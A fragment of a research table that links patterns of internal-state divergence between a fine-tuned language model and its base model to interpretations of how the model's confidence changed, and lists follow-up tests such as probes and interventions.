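| Predictions separate only in the last layers | A change in expression, or a new late computation | Run the fine-tuned late layers on the base model's early states and measure confidence, including on answers where the models agree |
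| States differ through much of the network, but a refitted probe recovers the same confidence | The same information in a new encoding | Alter the recovered state and see whether answers, hedging and bets change together |
| States differ throughout, and confidence separates right from wrong answers better | A revision that improved the credence | Repeat on new subjects, and check statements against their negations |
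| States differ throughout, and both the output and refitted probes separate right from wrong answers worse | Damage to the credence | Try nonlinear probes, other layers and other tokens before concluding that the information is gone |
| A state still predicts correctness, but altering it does not affect behaviour | A state that no longer plays the role of credence | Intervene at earlier tokens and on several layers at once |
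| No divergence at any depth | No change in whatever the base model has | Test the base model itself for coherence and use |
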